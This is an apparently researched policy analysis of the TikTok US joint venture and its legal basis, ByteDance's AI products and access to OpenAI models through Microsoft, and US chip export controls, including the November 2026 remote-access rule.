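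The venture's chief executive is Adam Presser, previously TikTok's head of operations and of trust and safety. Its seven-member board has an American majority and includes TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the directors would have credentials in national security and cybersecurity.

The work is divided as follows:

| | TikTok joint venture | ByteDance and its TikTok companies |
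|---|---|---|
| US user data | Controls it, in Oracle's cloud | May not access it directly |
| Recommendation algorithm | Operates, retrains and tests it | Own it and license it out |
| Content moderation for US users | Sets the policy | No role |
| Advertising, shopping and marketing | No role | Run them |
| Connection with the global app | No role | Manage it |

Vice President JD Vance valued the American business at about $14 billion, less than some estimates of its annual revenue. *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* (Gordon, 2026) suggests that the venture's limited role may explain the low price. ByteDance kept TikTok Shop, which accounts for almost a fifth of American social commerce (shopping inside social apps). The research firm eMarketer expects that share to reach almost a quarter by 2027.

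Bloomberg has reported that the venture may also pay ByteDance a licence fee of up to half its US profits, though this is unconfirmed. If the fee were half, and ByteDance also received 19.9 per cent of the remaining profits, it would get about 60 per cent of the total. The 19.9 per cent stake therefore probably understates ByteDance's financial interest in the venture by a wide margin.

ByteDance also shed some of its political trouble. Within days of the deal closing, users accused TikTok of suppressing posts critical of Trump. The venture blamed a power cut at a data centre. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said his office had confirmed cases of suppression, and he ordered an investigation. Gordon points out that the new owners now have to deal with such disputes.

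The deal was also meant to settle the case CFIUS opened in 2019. Trump amended his 2020 order on Musical.ly so that it would lapse once CFIUS signed an agreement with some of the new investors. The agreement must give those investors a financial incentive to follow the security terms.

### Why a licence and not a sale

In August 2020, after Trump's two orders, the Chinese government added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports, which need official permission. This gave Beijing a veto over any sale of TikTok's algorithm, and it insisted that the algorithm stay under Chinese control.

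A licence was easier for Beijing to accept than a sale, which would have given American owners the technology for good. Under a licence, ByteDance keeps the technology, and its use can be limited to one country or a fixed period. ByteDance also had commercial reasons to prefer a licence, because its algorithm serves TikTok's users in the rest of the world and a buyer could have used it to compete there. Beijing still had to agree, and Trump publicly thanked Xi Jinping for "ultimately, approving the Deal".

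US law required an end to cooperation on the algorithm, while China required the algorithm to remain Chinese, and it was very hard to satisfy both. Licensing the algorithm allows China to say that ByteDance never sold it and the United States to say that an American company operates it.

### Does a licensed algorithm satisfy the law?

When the deal closed, AP noted that it was unclear how ByteDance's continuing role fitted with the ban on "any cooperation". Trump had given the government's answer in his September order, finding that the deal would put the venture in control of the algorithm, the code and content moderation. All recommendation models that use American data would have to be retrained, and the government's "trusted security partners" would monitor software updates and data flows. On this view, supplying an algorithm is different from helping to operate it, just as a company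 can license a database program to a hospital without seeing patients' records.

The strength of this answer depends on what the venture changes. Retraining on American data changes the algorithm's parameters but does not rewrite its code, which determines how it learns and ranks videos. If ByteDance handed over a copy of the code once and the venture's engineers have maintained it since, it is reasonable to say the two companies don't cooperate on operating it. If engineers in Beijing keep writing improvements that the venture reviews and installs, the companies do cooperate in the ordinary sense of the word. The order provides for monitoring of updates but doesn't specify who writes them.

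The Supreme Court's reasoning helps the government. If the clause is meant to stop American data from going to China to train an algorithm, training inside Oracle's cloud largely deals with the problem. But the justices were explaining why Congress could pass the clause, not limiting what it covers, and Congress wrote "any cooperation".

ByteDance's role in advertising and shopping may be harder to defend than the licence. The law bans any operational relationship with ByteDance's companies, not just one involving the algorithm or data sharing. Those companies now sell the advertisements in the venture's feed, run a shop inside the same app and manage its connection with TikTok abroad. An advertising business usually wants data on who saw its advertisements, which could again raise the issue of data sharing. Trump's order finds that the deal precludes any operational relationship, but the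 reasons it gives do not mention advertising or shopping.

The critics have the better reading of the text, but it is hard to see who could enforce that reading. Congress let the president decide whether a divestiture qualifies. Opponents could challenge his decision only in the D.C. Circuit, and only within 90 days. Counting from the September order, that period ended on 24 December 2025, about a month before the deal closed. Even counting from the closing, it ended in April 2026. The Attorney General, who alone can bring an enforcement case, works for the president who approved the deal.

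That protects ByteDance as long as the White House is satisfied. Trump reserved the right to issue further orders on the matter, and a future president could decide that the same commercial ties break the law.

### TikTok returns to government phones

A separate law, the No TikTok on Government Devices Act of December 2022, had banned the app from federal phones and computers. On 10 August 2026 Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, withdrew the instructions that put the ban into effect and told agencies that they could use TikTok again. In *Rescission of M-23-13*, Vought (2026) cited no new security assessment, and the only reason he gave was a legal opinion from the Justice Department.

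That opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), is dated 16 July but records earlier advice. The office, which interprets the law for the executive branch, told the White House on 3 February that the ban would no longer apply if the facts showed that the original risks were gone. On 6 March the joint venture's general counsel, AnnaLou Tirol, sent the White House a letter describing the venture's safeguards. Four days later the office advised that her account was sufficient.

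Several agencies launched TikTok accounts on 21 July, almost three weeks before Vought's memo, according to NOTUS's *Federal Employees Can Use TikTok Again*. The White House had opened its own account in August 2025, while ByteDance still owned the whole app.

The 2022 law covers "the social networking service TikTok" and any successor "developed or provided by" ByteDance or an entity that ByteDance owns. The office argued that:

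1. the words about ByteDance also limit what "TikTok" means, so the ban covers only a TikTok that ByteDance or a company it owns develops or provides;
2. ByteDance no longer provides the American app, because the venture runs it, and no longer develops it, because the venture is retraining and updating the algorithm;
3. ByteDance does not "own" the venture, because owning a company means having a controlling stake in it.

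The argument about ownership is fairly convincing. Few people would say that someone with a fifth of a company's shares owns it, and the lawyers note that Meta's ordinary shareholders do not own Meta in the usual sense. The rest is weaker. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt's *tiktok ban*, thinks a plain reading still bans the app because Congress named TikTok and then added its successors. He also notes that Americans never had to switch to a new app.

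Retraining an algorithm is also very different from developing an app. ByteDance built the app and still owns the algorithm, but the lawyers did not discuss the licence. They also described the venture as "wholly controlled by American interests", although an Emirati firm holds a third of the managing investors' shares.

The lawyers acknowledged that the 2024 law has an exception for qualified divestitures and the 2022 law has none, which could mean that Congress wanted a stricter rule for government devices. They conceded that this comparison "could point in either direction" and relied instead on the purpose of the two laws, which was to keep American data from the Chinese government. The facts they used to show that the venture meets this purpose came from Tirol's letter, so their conclusion depends heavily on the company's description of itself. They also acknowledged that different facts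 could cast doubt on their interpretation.

Agencies may still keep TikTok off their devices. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, sees "very little benefit for very high risk" in allowing it, quoted in EPIC's *FedScoop* (2026). *TikTok reversal exposes limits of security claims* (2026), by the academic Chen Hong in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, argued that a serious technical flaw could not have disappeared just because the shareholders and directors changed. That is right about technical flaws, but American officials mainly objected to who could give TikTok's engineers orders. A change of control can address that objection, but it does so fully only if ByteDance's engineers no longer work on the American app's code.

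### What Congress has done since

Some members of Congress have said the deal leaves China able to manipulate what Americans see, but so far they have mostly tried to get TikTok to answer questions. In July 2026, a congressional aide said that Will Farrell, the security chief of TikTok's American business, would testify to a House committee on 15 September (Rozen, 2026, *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House*). *TikTok chief security officer to testify before US House amid regulatory scrutiny* (The News International, 2026) called the session, before the Select Committee on China, the first major congressional inquiry into the company since its restructuring.

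TikTok unexpectedly pulled out. Its representatives are now due at an open roundtable with the same committee on 15 December, according to *The Information* (2026), a summary by the Russian newspaper Kommersant of a report from the American news site of that name. The committee plans to ask about Chinese influence over the algorithm and the protection of Americans' data. Knowing who writes the updates to the licensed code and what ByteDance's advertising business learns about American users would do a lot to show whether the split is real.

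## How has the dispute affected ByteDance's AI products and its use of American models?

Congress aimed the 2024 divestiture law at TikTok, but the law covers almost every consumer app ByteDance runs in the United States, including AI apps. One of these, an AI homework helper, went offline along with TikTok in January 2025. The dispute has had much less effect on ByteDance's access to American AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse to sell to most Chinese-owned companies, whether or not those companies own a social network. But Microsoft sells ByteDance OpenAI's models on a large scale.

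### How the law reaches AI apps

The law Congress passed covers every app ByteDance operates, so it can be applied to an AI app without a new finding. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of TikTok Under the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications* (2024) also describes the law as covering ByteDance's apps in general. Trump's September 2025 order, published by the White House, likewise describes it as regulating apps from TikTok and "any other subsidiary" of ByteDance.

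If ByteDance released a chatbot in the United States, the law would cover it from the first download. The same chatbot from Alibaba would not be covered unless the president designated it, and most chatbots lack the social features that a designation requires. The companies are treated differently only because Congress named ByteDance in the law over TikTok and wrote the clause broadly enough to cover everything else the company makes.

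The law is much weaker against ByteDance's models than against its apps. If an American company pays to send requests to a ByteDance model and builds its own app on the answers, that company operates the app. The same is true of someone who downloads an open-weight ByteDance model and runs it on their own servers. The government could argue that ByteDance "indirectly" operates such a product, but this would be a stretch because the law's explanation of that word refers to parents, subsidiaries and affiliates. Under this law, ByteDance could therefore probably sell AI to American businesses more safely than to American consumers.

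### What happened in January 2025

When the deadline arrived, ByteDance briefly took TikTok and its other apps offline (Fortune, 2026). Apple listed eleven ByteDance apps that it could no longer offer to Americans, including CapCut, Lemon8, the photo editor Hypic and the office software Lark. The list also included Gauth, an AI study app that solves homework problems from a photograph.

Gauth is the clearest case of a ByteDance AI product losing American users because of the TikTok dispute. The government had not published any finding that Gauth was dangerous. The law aimed at TikTok also cut the American studio Second Dinner off from customers of its card game Marvel Snap, which a ByteDance subsidiary published. Second Dinner said afterwards that it would look for a new publisher.

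TikTok came back within a day, but Apple and Google did not return it to their stores until 13 February, after the Justice Department had assured them that they would not face penalties. They had reason to be cautious, since the maximum penalty is $5,000 a user. Lemon8, a fairly small ByteDance app, has a little over a million American users, according to Asia Tech Review's *TikTok US deal looks like a major win for ByteDance*. The maximum penalty for carrying it would therefore be more than $5 billion, far more than any store could expect to earn from it.

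### What the joint venture changed

The TikTok joint venture improved the position of some of these apps. Its announcement, republished by Silver Lake, says the venture's safeguards will also cover CapCut, Lemon8 and "a portfolio of other apps and websites in the U.S." Trump's earlier order was similarly vague, finding that the deal would free TikTok "and certain other applications" from a foreign adversary's control, as quoted in *EO Brings US TikTok $14B Deal Closer to Finalizing* (Crouse, 2025). A House Republican Policy Committee memo went further, saying the deal places TikTok, Lemon8, CapCut and "associated apps" under US control.

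These descriptions differ, because a company can apply security safeguards to an app without owning it or deciding what goes into it. The law's exemption requires a qualified divestiture of the particular app, so CapCut's legal position depends on Trump's finding rather than on the safeguards.

It also matters which apps are in the portfolio, and none of the three descriptions names Gauth, the chatbot Dola or the coding tool Trae. If an app is outside the deal and still available to Americans, the law still forbids app stores and hosting companies from supporting it, and the period of non-enforcement in Trump's order ended on 23 January 2026. Companies that support it would be relying on the Attorney General not to enforce the law. Any new ByteDance AI app would be in the same position unless the venture took it over and the president approved the arrangement.

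CapCut raises a harder question because it is the most obvious way for ByteDance to offer its video models to Americans. If ByteDance ran a Seed model that generated videos inside the American CapCut, that would look like the "operational relationship" the law forbids. If the venture ran its own copy under licence, the government could defend the arrangement in the same way as the one for the TikTok algorithm, but the defence would have the same weaknesses.

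### Politics, copyright or competition?

ByteDance's other AI products have had trouble abroad for different reasons, and politics explains less of it than one might expect.

Seedance 2.0, which ByteDance held back after Hollywood's copyright complaints, is the best documented case. American companies face the same complaints. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, the San Francisco maker of an image generator, in June 2025. At most, a Chinese owner may find it harder to win sympathy in such a dispute.

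The evidence is thinner on whether the dispute affected ByteDance's overseas chatbot, which launched as Cici in 2023 and was later renamed Dola. Most of its users have been in countries such as Indonesia, Malaysia and Mexico, not the United States. Fear of the 2024 law could explain this, since the law would cover the app as soon as Americans could download it. Competition could also explain it, because ChatGPT was already well established in America and ByteDance had no popular chatbot brand there. I don't think the public evidence is good enough to choose between these explanations.

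Forbes reported in January 2024 that the websites and policies of Cici and several sister apps did not mention ByteDance, which suggests that the company regarded its own name as a liability. ByteDance confirmed that the apps used OpenAI's models, which it bought through Microsoft. At least some of its early AI products for foreign users therefore depended on an American supplier.

Trae, a program that helps people write software, went further in this direction. ByteDance released it abroad in January 2025, the month its other apps went offline in America, and at first gave users free access to leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Programmers can download Trae from its website, so it does not need Apple's or Google's app stores. That makes it less vulnerable in practice than Gauth, though the law also covers desktop programs and the companies that host them. Trae's setback came from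 Anthropic.

Seed has also been developing its own models for foreign markets, which would reduce the need to buy American ones. Current and former employees told The Information that several teams were working on them. The Information reported that ByteDance faced technical difficulties with the models, and that the political and regulatory trouble around TikTok could complicate its global plans. That reporting doesn't show that ByteDance cancelled or delayed a particular model because of the political trouble.

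Of the known setbacks, only the January 2025 shutdown clearly resulted from the TikTok law. The law may also have discouraged launches that ByteDance never announced.

### Why OpenAI and Anthropic refuse

OpenAI does not offer its models in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking traffic from countries it does not support. A Chinese company can get around a rule based on customer location fairly easily by opening a subsidiary in Singapore and signing up from there.

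Anthropic closed that gap in September 2025 by announcing that it would refuse to serve companies controlled from places where it does not sell, wherever those companies operate. This includes any company more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a place. ByteDance removed Anthropic's Claude models from Trae in November 2025.

The 50 per cent threshold works differently from the one in the 2024 law because it depends on where the owning company has its headquarters, not on the nationality of that company's shareholders. A Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance therefore counts as owned by a company run from Beijing, even though ByteDance's shareholders are mostly foreign. The TikTok joint venture is in a much better position, since ByteDance owns only 19.9 per cent of it. Selling most of a business can therefore restore its access to a supplier, but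 moving a subsidiary abroad can't.

Anthropic's reasons closely resemble Washington's case against TikTok. It said that Chinese law could compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies could use its models to help China's military or to improve competing models by distillation. *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models*, a June 2026 Bloomberg article by Ford and Hawkins, summarises both American developers' concerns as theft of intellectual property and harmful use.

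This is arguably political risk, even though no government made the decision and a developer has a commercial interest in keeping its best models away from competitors. The argument about Chinese law depends on what the Chinese state can demand, and no customer can remove that concern by behaving well. For ByteDance, the effect was the same as a government ban on one supplier. Trae survived because it could offer other models, including OpenAI's, but it lost models that many programmers preferred, in a market where they can switch tools in an afternoon.

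### How Microsoft sells ByteDance OpenAI's models

Despite OpenAI's refusal, Microsoft can sell OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, under the two companies' partnership, and it sets its own policy on who may buy them in China. ByteDance has generally been Microsoft's largest AI customer in recent years, Ford and Hawkins reported, citing people familiar with the business. ByteDance was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, and OpenAI's models made up most of its AI use.

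Other Chinese companies also buy from Microsoft, including Tencent, the delivery company Meituan and the payments company Ant Group. Judson Althoff, then Microsoft's chief commercial officer, told sales staff in July 2025 that Azure's AI revenue was growing faster in China than anywhere else. Azure's AI revenue in China had roughly tripled in the year to June 2025, after rising 400 per cent the year before. Taken literally, those figures mean it grew about fifteenfold in two years, but it must have started from a low base, because China supplied only about 1.5 per cent of Microsoft's total revenue in 2024.

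Microsoft does not put OpenAI's models on servers in China because it fears that someone could steal them. Chinese customers instead send requests over the internet to data centres in places such as Singapore and receive the answers. This protects the models' parameters but does nothing to stop distillation.

To deal with that danger, Microsoft uses automated monitoring to look for customers building competing products, and limits its sales in China to established companies. But people familiar with the process told Ford and Hawkins that Chinese customers are monitored no more closely than others, and that no system could completely prevent misuse. A company's requests for thousands of worked programming problems could look much the same whether its engineers need them or it wants to train its own model on them.

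It is unclear how ByteDance uses the models. Much of the Chinese companies' spending on Azure supports their expansion outside China, which fits ByteDance's earlier use of OpenAI's models in Cici. Microsoft believes that ByteDance uses the models mainly for tasks including software development, according to *字节跳动拟追加5亿美元微软云服务合同* (吕, 2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. ByteDance may use them for both purposes, but neither suggests that its main product, Doubao, depends on OpenAI, since ByteDance trains its own models for Doubao.

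### The $500 million deal

On 18 November 2026, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported, citing two people with knowledge of the talks, that ByteDance was in advanced talks to spend about $500 million more with Microsoft, mainly on OpenAI's models. If the new money covered a single year, it would increase ByteDance's Azure spending by about half.

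OpenAI had complained to Microsoft in recent months that Chinese companies were distilling its models, and it feared the deal could make the problem worse, Bangura (2026) reported in *TikTok owner nears $500 million deal for Microsoft servers*. Ford and Hawkins had reported similar private complaints in June but could not establish what changes, if any, OpenAI had asked Microsoft to make.

The reports do not accuse ByteDance of distilling OpenAI's models. *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) says this explicitly and adds that a separate report in October accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of doing so. Headlines that mention ByteDance alongside OpenAI's fears can easily suggest otherwise.

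Microsoft's defence is known only at second hand. It reportedly believes ByteDance mostly uses the models for work such as software development, which is an ordinary business use. DoNews' *字节跳动拟增购5亿美元Azure云服务引OpenAI不满* (2026) adds that Microsoft said it had found no evidence of distillation and stressed that customers must follow its rules. An AI model wrote that brief, so I would not put much weight on it. Even if it is accurate, how reassuring the lack of evidence is depends on how good the monitoring was.

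Members of Congress objected on broader grounds. On the day of the report, the House Select Committee on the CCP asked Microsoft for a bipartisan briefing. In the committee's statement, *Moolenaar* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar said that Microsoft "should not sell AI tools to ByteDance" and noted that Microsoft has important Pentagon contracts. He said that ByteDance works hand in hand with the Chinese Communist Party and that American technology companies should not play both sides of the AI race.

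Moolenaar mentions neither TikTok nor distillation in his argument. If the aim is to stop American companies from helping China catch up, it makes little difference whether ByteDance copies OpenAI's models or uses them to write better software faster. An AI developer will probably use a good coding model on the software around its own models, which could speed up its research without any distillation. Better monitoring by Microsoft could therefore address OpenAI's complaint but not Moolenaar's.

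A request for a briefing cannot block a sale. The mention of the Pentagon may matter more, because Microsoft has a lot of government business to protect and ByteDance's $500 million is small compared with Microsoft's total revenue.

吕 reported that the deal was still incomplete on 19 November. Neither company had announced an outcome by early December. If Microsoft withdrew, ByteDance could do much of the same work with its own models and some of the rest with downloaded open-weight models, but it could no longer choose the best model for each task. Doubao's users in China would probably notice very little, while the loss would affect ByteDance's programmers and its products abroad more.

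### How ByteDance compares with Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu

Comparing ByteDance with three Chinese AI developers that do not own an app like TikTok helps separate the effects of TikTok from those of Chinese ownership. Alibaba is a large e-commerce and cloud company that makes the Qwen models. DeepSeek is a research company in Hangzhou that became famous in January 2025 for a cheap and capable reasoning model. Zhipu, based in Beijing, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.

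| Channel of risk | ByteDance | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The 2024 law covers all its consumer apps | The 2024 law does not name it; American companies use its open-weight models | Several US states ban its app from government devices; its open-weight models remain available | Its open-weight models are available to Americans |
| Chips | US controls on China apply | US controls on China apply | US controls on China apply | The same controls, plus the Entity List |
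| Models and cloud services | OpenAI and Anthropic refuse; Microsoft sells | OpenAI and Anthropic refuse; Microsoft sells to its affiliate Ant Group | OpenAI and Anthropic refuse | OpenAI and Anthropic refuse |
| Capital | Private; borrows from American and other banks | Shares trade in New York and Hong Kong | Grew with money from a Chinese hedge fund | Listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 |

Of the four companies, ByteDance is in the worst position to reach American users. The other three face no automatic ban on their apps, and many of their American customers use their models without ever opening a Chinese app. A joint investigation by two House committees, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to trace. Airbnb's chief executive, for example, said in October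 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen. ByteDance has also released some open-weight models, but it benefits less from this kind of use because it keeps its leading models closed.

Zhipu has a harder time getting chips than ByteDance, even though it has no large American audience, because the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025. Companies on that list cannot receive goods or technology subject to US export rules unless the supplier gets a licence, which officials usually refuse. The government said that Zhipu had helped to modernise China's military through AI, a reason unrelated to social media content or Americans' personal data.

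Zhipu's recent models have also raised concerns in Washington about cyberattacks. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, about as well as an American model that its maker had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the US standards agency NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. A company can therefore attract political attention by releasing a strong open-weight model, even if it holds no American data.

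The refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic affect ByteDance, Tencent, Meituan and Ant, so the TikTok dispute cannot explain them. Microsoft has been willing to supply all four, and ByteDance has become its largest AI customer despite having the longest political quarrel with Washington of the four. That would be odd if TikTok had made ByteDance uniquely unacceptable to American suppliers.

TikTok may still have made ByteDance a more attractive target for the China committee. The committee asked Microsoft about ByteDance in November, although Ford and Hawkins had named the other buyers too five months earlier. It is also pressing TikTok for answers. But the November report concerned a ByteDance deal, and ByteDance spends more than the other buyers, so the committee might have singled it out even if it had never owned TikTok.

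The companies differ most in their access to capital, mostly for commercial reasons. ByteDance can fund its AI from the profits of Douyin, TikTok and its other businesses. According to the House committees, leading Chinese developers make heavy losses and are supported by state funds and subsidised computing. That support may help a company withstand American restrictions, but it also gives the US government another reason to treat the company as an arm of the Chinese state. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong a year after it was added to the Entity List, so American sanctions do not necessarily keep a Chinese AI developer off the stock market. ByteDance has more money but remains unlisted. Since January 2025, a US Treasury rule has restricted American investment in Chinese AI developers generally, but it exempts most purchases of publicly traded shares, so it affects a private company seeking American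 investors more than a listed one like Alibaba.

In their foreword, the committees' chairmen compared Chinese AI models with Huawei and ZTE's network equipment and DJI's drones. Americans bought those products because they were cheap and good, and the government later struggled to remove them. The comparison would apply to Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM even if TikTok had never existed. Selling the rest of TikTok might free ByteDance's apps from a law written for the company, but ByteDance would still face the same objections as its Chinese competitors over chips and models.

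## How does ByteDance obtain advanced chips, and what has the US done about it?

To get computing power for AI, ByteDance buys Nvidia chips for data centres in China, rents Nvidia chips in other countries, buys Chinese chips, and is designing its own. The rented chips are the most powerful it can use. Until November 2026, US export controls let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not legally buy. A new rule requires a licence to supply them with anything larger than a small cluster.

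The four sources are not interchangeable, because training a large model demands more of the hardware than running one. The thousands of chips used in training must constantly exchange results, so chip speed, the connections between chips and reliable software all matter. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, can be split into many smaller jobs that slower chips can handle if they have enough fast memory.

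### Nvidia chips for use in China

The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. They included the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within US limits. The H20 has fast memory but only about a seventh of the computing power of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, so it runs models well but trains them slowly.

The US government changed its policy on this weaker chip twice in 2025. In April it told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant licences, and Nvidia later agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent.

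The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that promise into regulation in January. Officials now judge each licence application for such chips on its merits, whereas before they presumed they would refuse. Among other conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume the maker sells for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen for unauthorised remote users. The Decoder notes that the relaxation excludes Blackwell, Nvidia's newer generation of chips.

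The H200 matters to ByteDance because it can train large models. It computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The South China Morning Post reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Washington and Beijing allowed H200 sales, up from about 85 billion in 2025.

Beijing was the bigger obstacle. In September 2025 China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to the Financial Times. Beijing then opposed purchases of the H200 too. Chinese officials want customers for the country's own chipmakers, and they have good reason to distrust a supplier that Washington can cut off at short notice. ByteDance therefore faces political risk from both governments, as Beijing has blocked a purchase that Washington had approved.

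### Computing rented abroad

Engineers in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia by sending code and data over the internet to a data centre there and getting back the finished parameters. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that ByteDance and Alibaba were training their latest models this way in Southeast Asia, according to *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026).

This was lawful because of how BIS defined an export. It advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). When a chip went to a Malaysian company's data centre, only the shipment to Malaysia counted as an export, not the rental of computing time to ByteDance.

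The biggest such arrangement to become public involves Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company that rents out AI hardware. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that Aolani planned to install about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia for ByteDance. Aolani would own the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Nvidia said ByteDance could legally use such a cluster if the cluster's builders had followed the export rules.

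The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani told the Journal that it was operating with about $100 million of hardware, according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. Aolani would have to grow about 25-fold for a single customer, mostly with outside money. ByteDance was also discussing capacity in Indonesia, and it rents from larger operators such as Bridge Data Centres and DayOne.

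### Chinese chips and ByteDance's own designs

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend about $5.5 billion on chips in China that year, with about 60 per cent of the orders going to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon. It planned to spend another $6.8 billion abroad, where it could use better Nvidia chips for training. The planned split makes sense, with Chinese chips used to run Doubao for users at home and Nvidia chips abroad used to train the next model.

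Chinese chips can train models, but with more difficulty than Nvidia's. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips that year, failed to finish, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. Zhipu announced in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator entirely on Ascend chips, though that is a much smaller task than training a leading language model. Supply is also limited because Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines.

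In May 2025, BIS warned that anyone using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked breaking US export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology. The warning has little effect inside China, but it would matter more if ByteDance wanted to install Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's in Malaysia.

ByteDance's own chip is for inference. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the company was negotiating with Samsung to manufacture it and hoped to make at least 100,000 that year. ByteDance called the information about its chip project inaccurate. If the report is right, the chip could do some of the work of running Doubao and free Nvidia chips for training.

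But US rules still apply to a chip that ByteDance designs and a South Korean factory makes, because leading factories depend on American equipment and software. BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the factory can show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country such as China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster. ByteDance could avoid that problem by using a Chinese factory, but it would then compete with Huawei and others for scarce capacity.

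### Controls that follow the parent company

The first broad US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, mostly depended on where a chip was going, so a Chinese company could in principle avoid them by buying through a subsidiary in another country. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route by requiring a licence when the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going. It also introduced total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power that the later rules use.

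In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which replaced these provisions with a worldwide licensing system. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule, but did not formally repeal it. Nvidia's customers then had to work out whether the older restriction on Chinese subsidiaries applied again.

On Sunday 31 May 2026 BIS published guidance that it would enforce licence requirements for companies headquartered in China even when the buyers were outside China. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the guidance as closing a loophole that the administration had left open for a year, and adds that nobody knows how many chips were shipped through it. 황, by contrast, describes the guidance as confirming a requirement that already existed.

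The disagreement matters because anyone who sold chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary during that year may have broken the law, unless the licence requirement was new. BIS has the better formal argument, because it had never repealed the Diffusion Rule, which required licences almost everywhere. Sellers can reply that the government had announced it would not enforce the rule, so it should have expected people to stop following it. App stores faced much the same problem when they carried TikTok in 2025, relying on a promise not to prosecute.

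The guidance did not require data centres to switch off chips they already had, and it did not stop suppliers from servicing those chips. It also did not affect Aolani's plan, because Aolani would own the hardware and ByteDance would only rent it.

Congress was already working on the rental problem. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reported that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. The bill would let the government control remote access to American technology as it controls shipments. House passage alone does not make a bill law, but BIS eventually found a way to act under its existing powers.

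### What the remote-access rule requires

BIS released the new rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. The rule regulates the rental of chips by regulating the chips' export. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export an advanced chip, re-export it from one foreign country to another or transfer it within a foreign country if:

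- the company has "knowledge" that the chip is for a data centre that will supply computing power, directly or indirectly, to certain customers;
- those customers have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a list that includes China;
- the volume of computing power is significant, which the rule sets at more than 12,000,000 TPP.

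"Knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A supplier that had read press reports about Aolani's plans for ByteDance could hardly claim ignorance on the grounds that the order form named only Aolani. Under the rule, sellers and data centres should also investigate who owns their customers. The rule also covers indirect access through a middleman (박, 2026, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단*).

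The rule counts "linked data centers" together to stop operators from staying below the limit by dividing the work among several buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single unit. An operator that rents ByteDance 700 H100 chips in each of ten linked buildings needs a licence, while ten unconnected operators renting it 700 each might not. Splitting the work among unconnected operators would make it very difficult to train a large model, because the chips need to exchange data quickly, but it would affect inference less.

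The rule also applies if plans for the chips change after they are bought. If a data centre buys chips for a Japanese bank and later rents them to ByteDance, it may need a licence at that point. Sellers also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server. US export rules often exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but this control does not.

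Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Under the text, those that continue without a licence after that date will "face future export restrictions". A data centre that has all the chips it wants might be tempted to keep serving ByteDance, but it would risk losing access to the next generation of chips. BIS says it will review applications case by case, so there is no flat ban, but operators have little idea of their chances.

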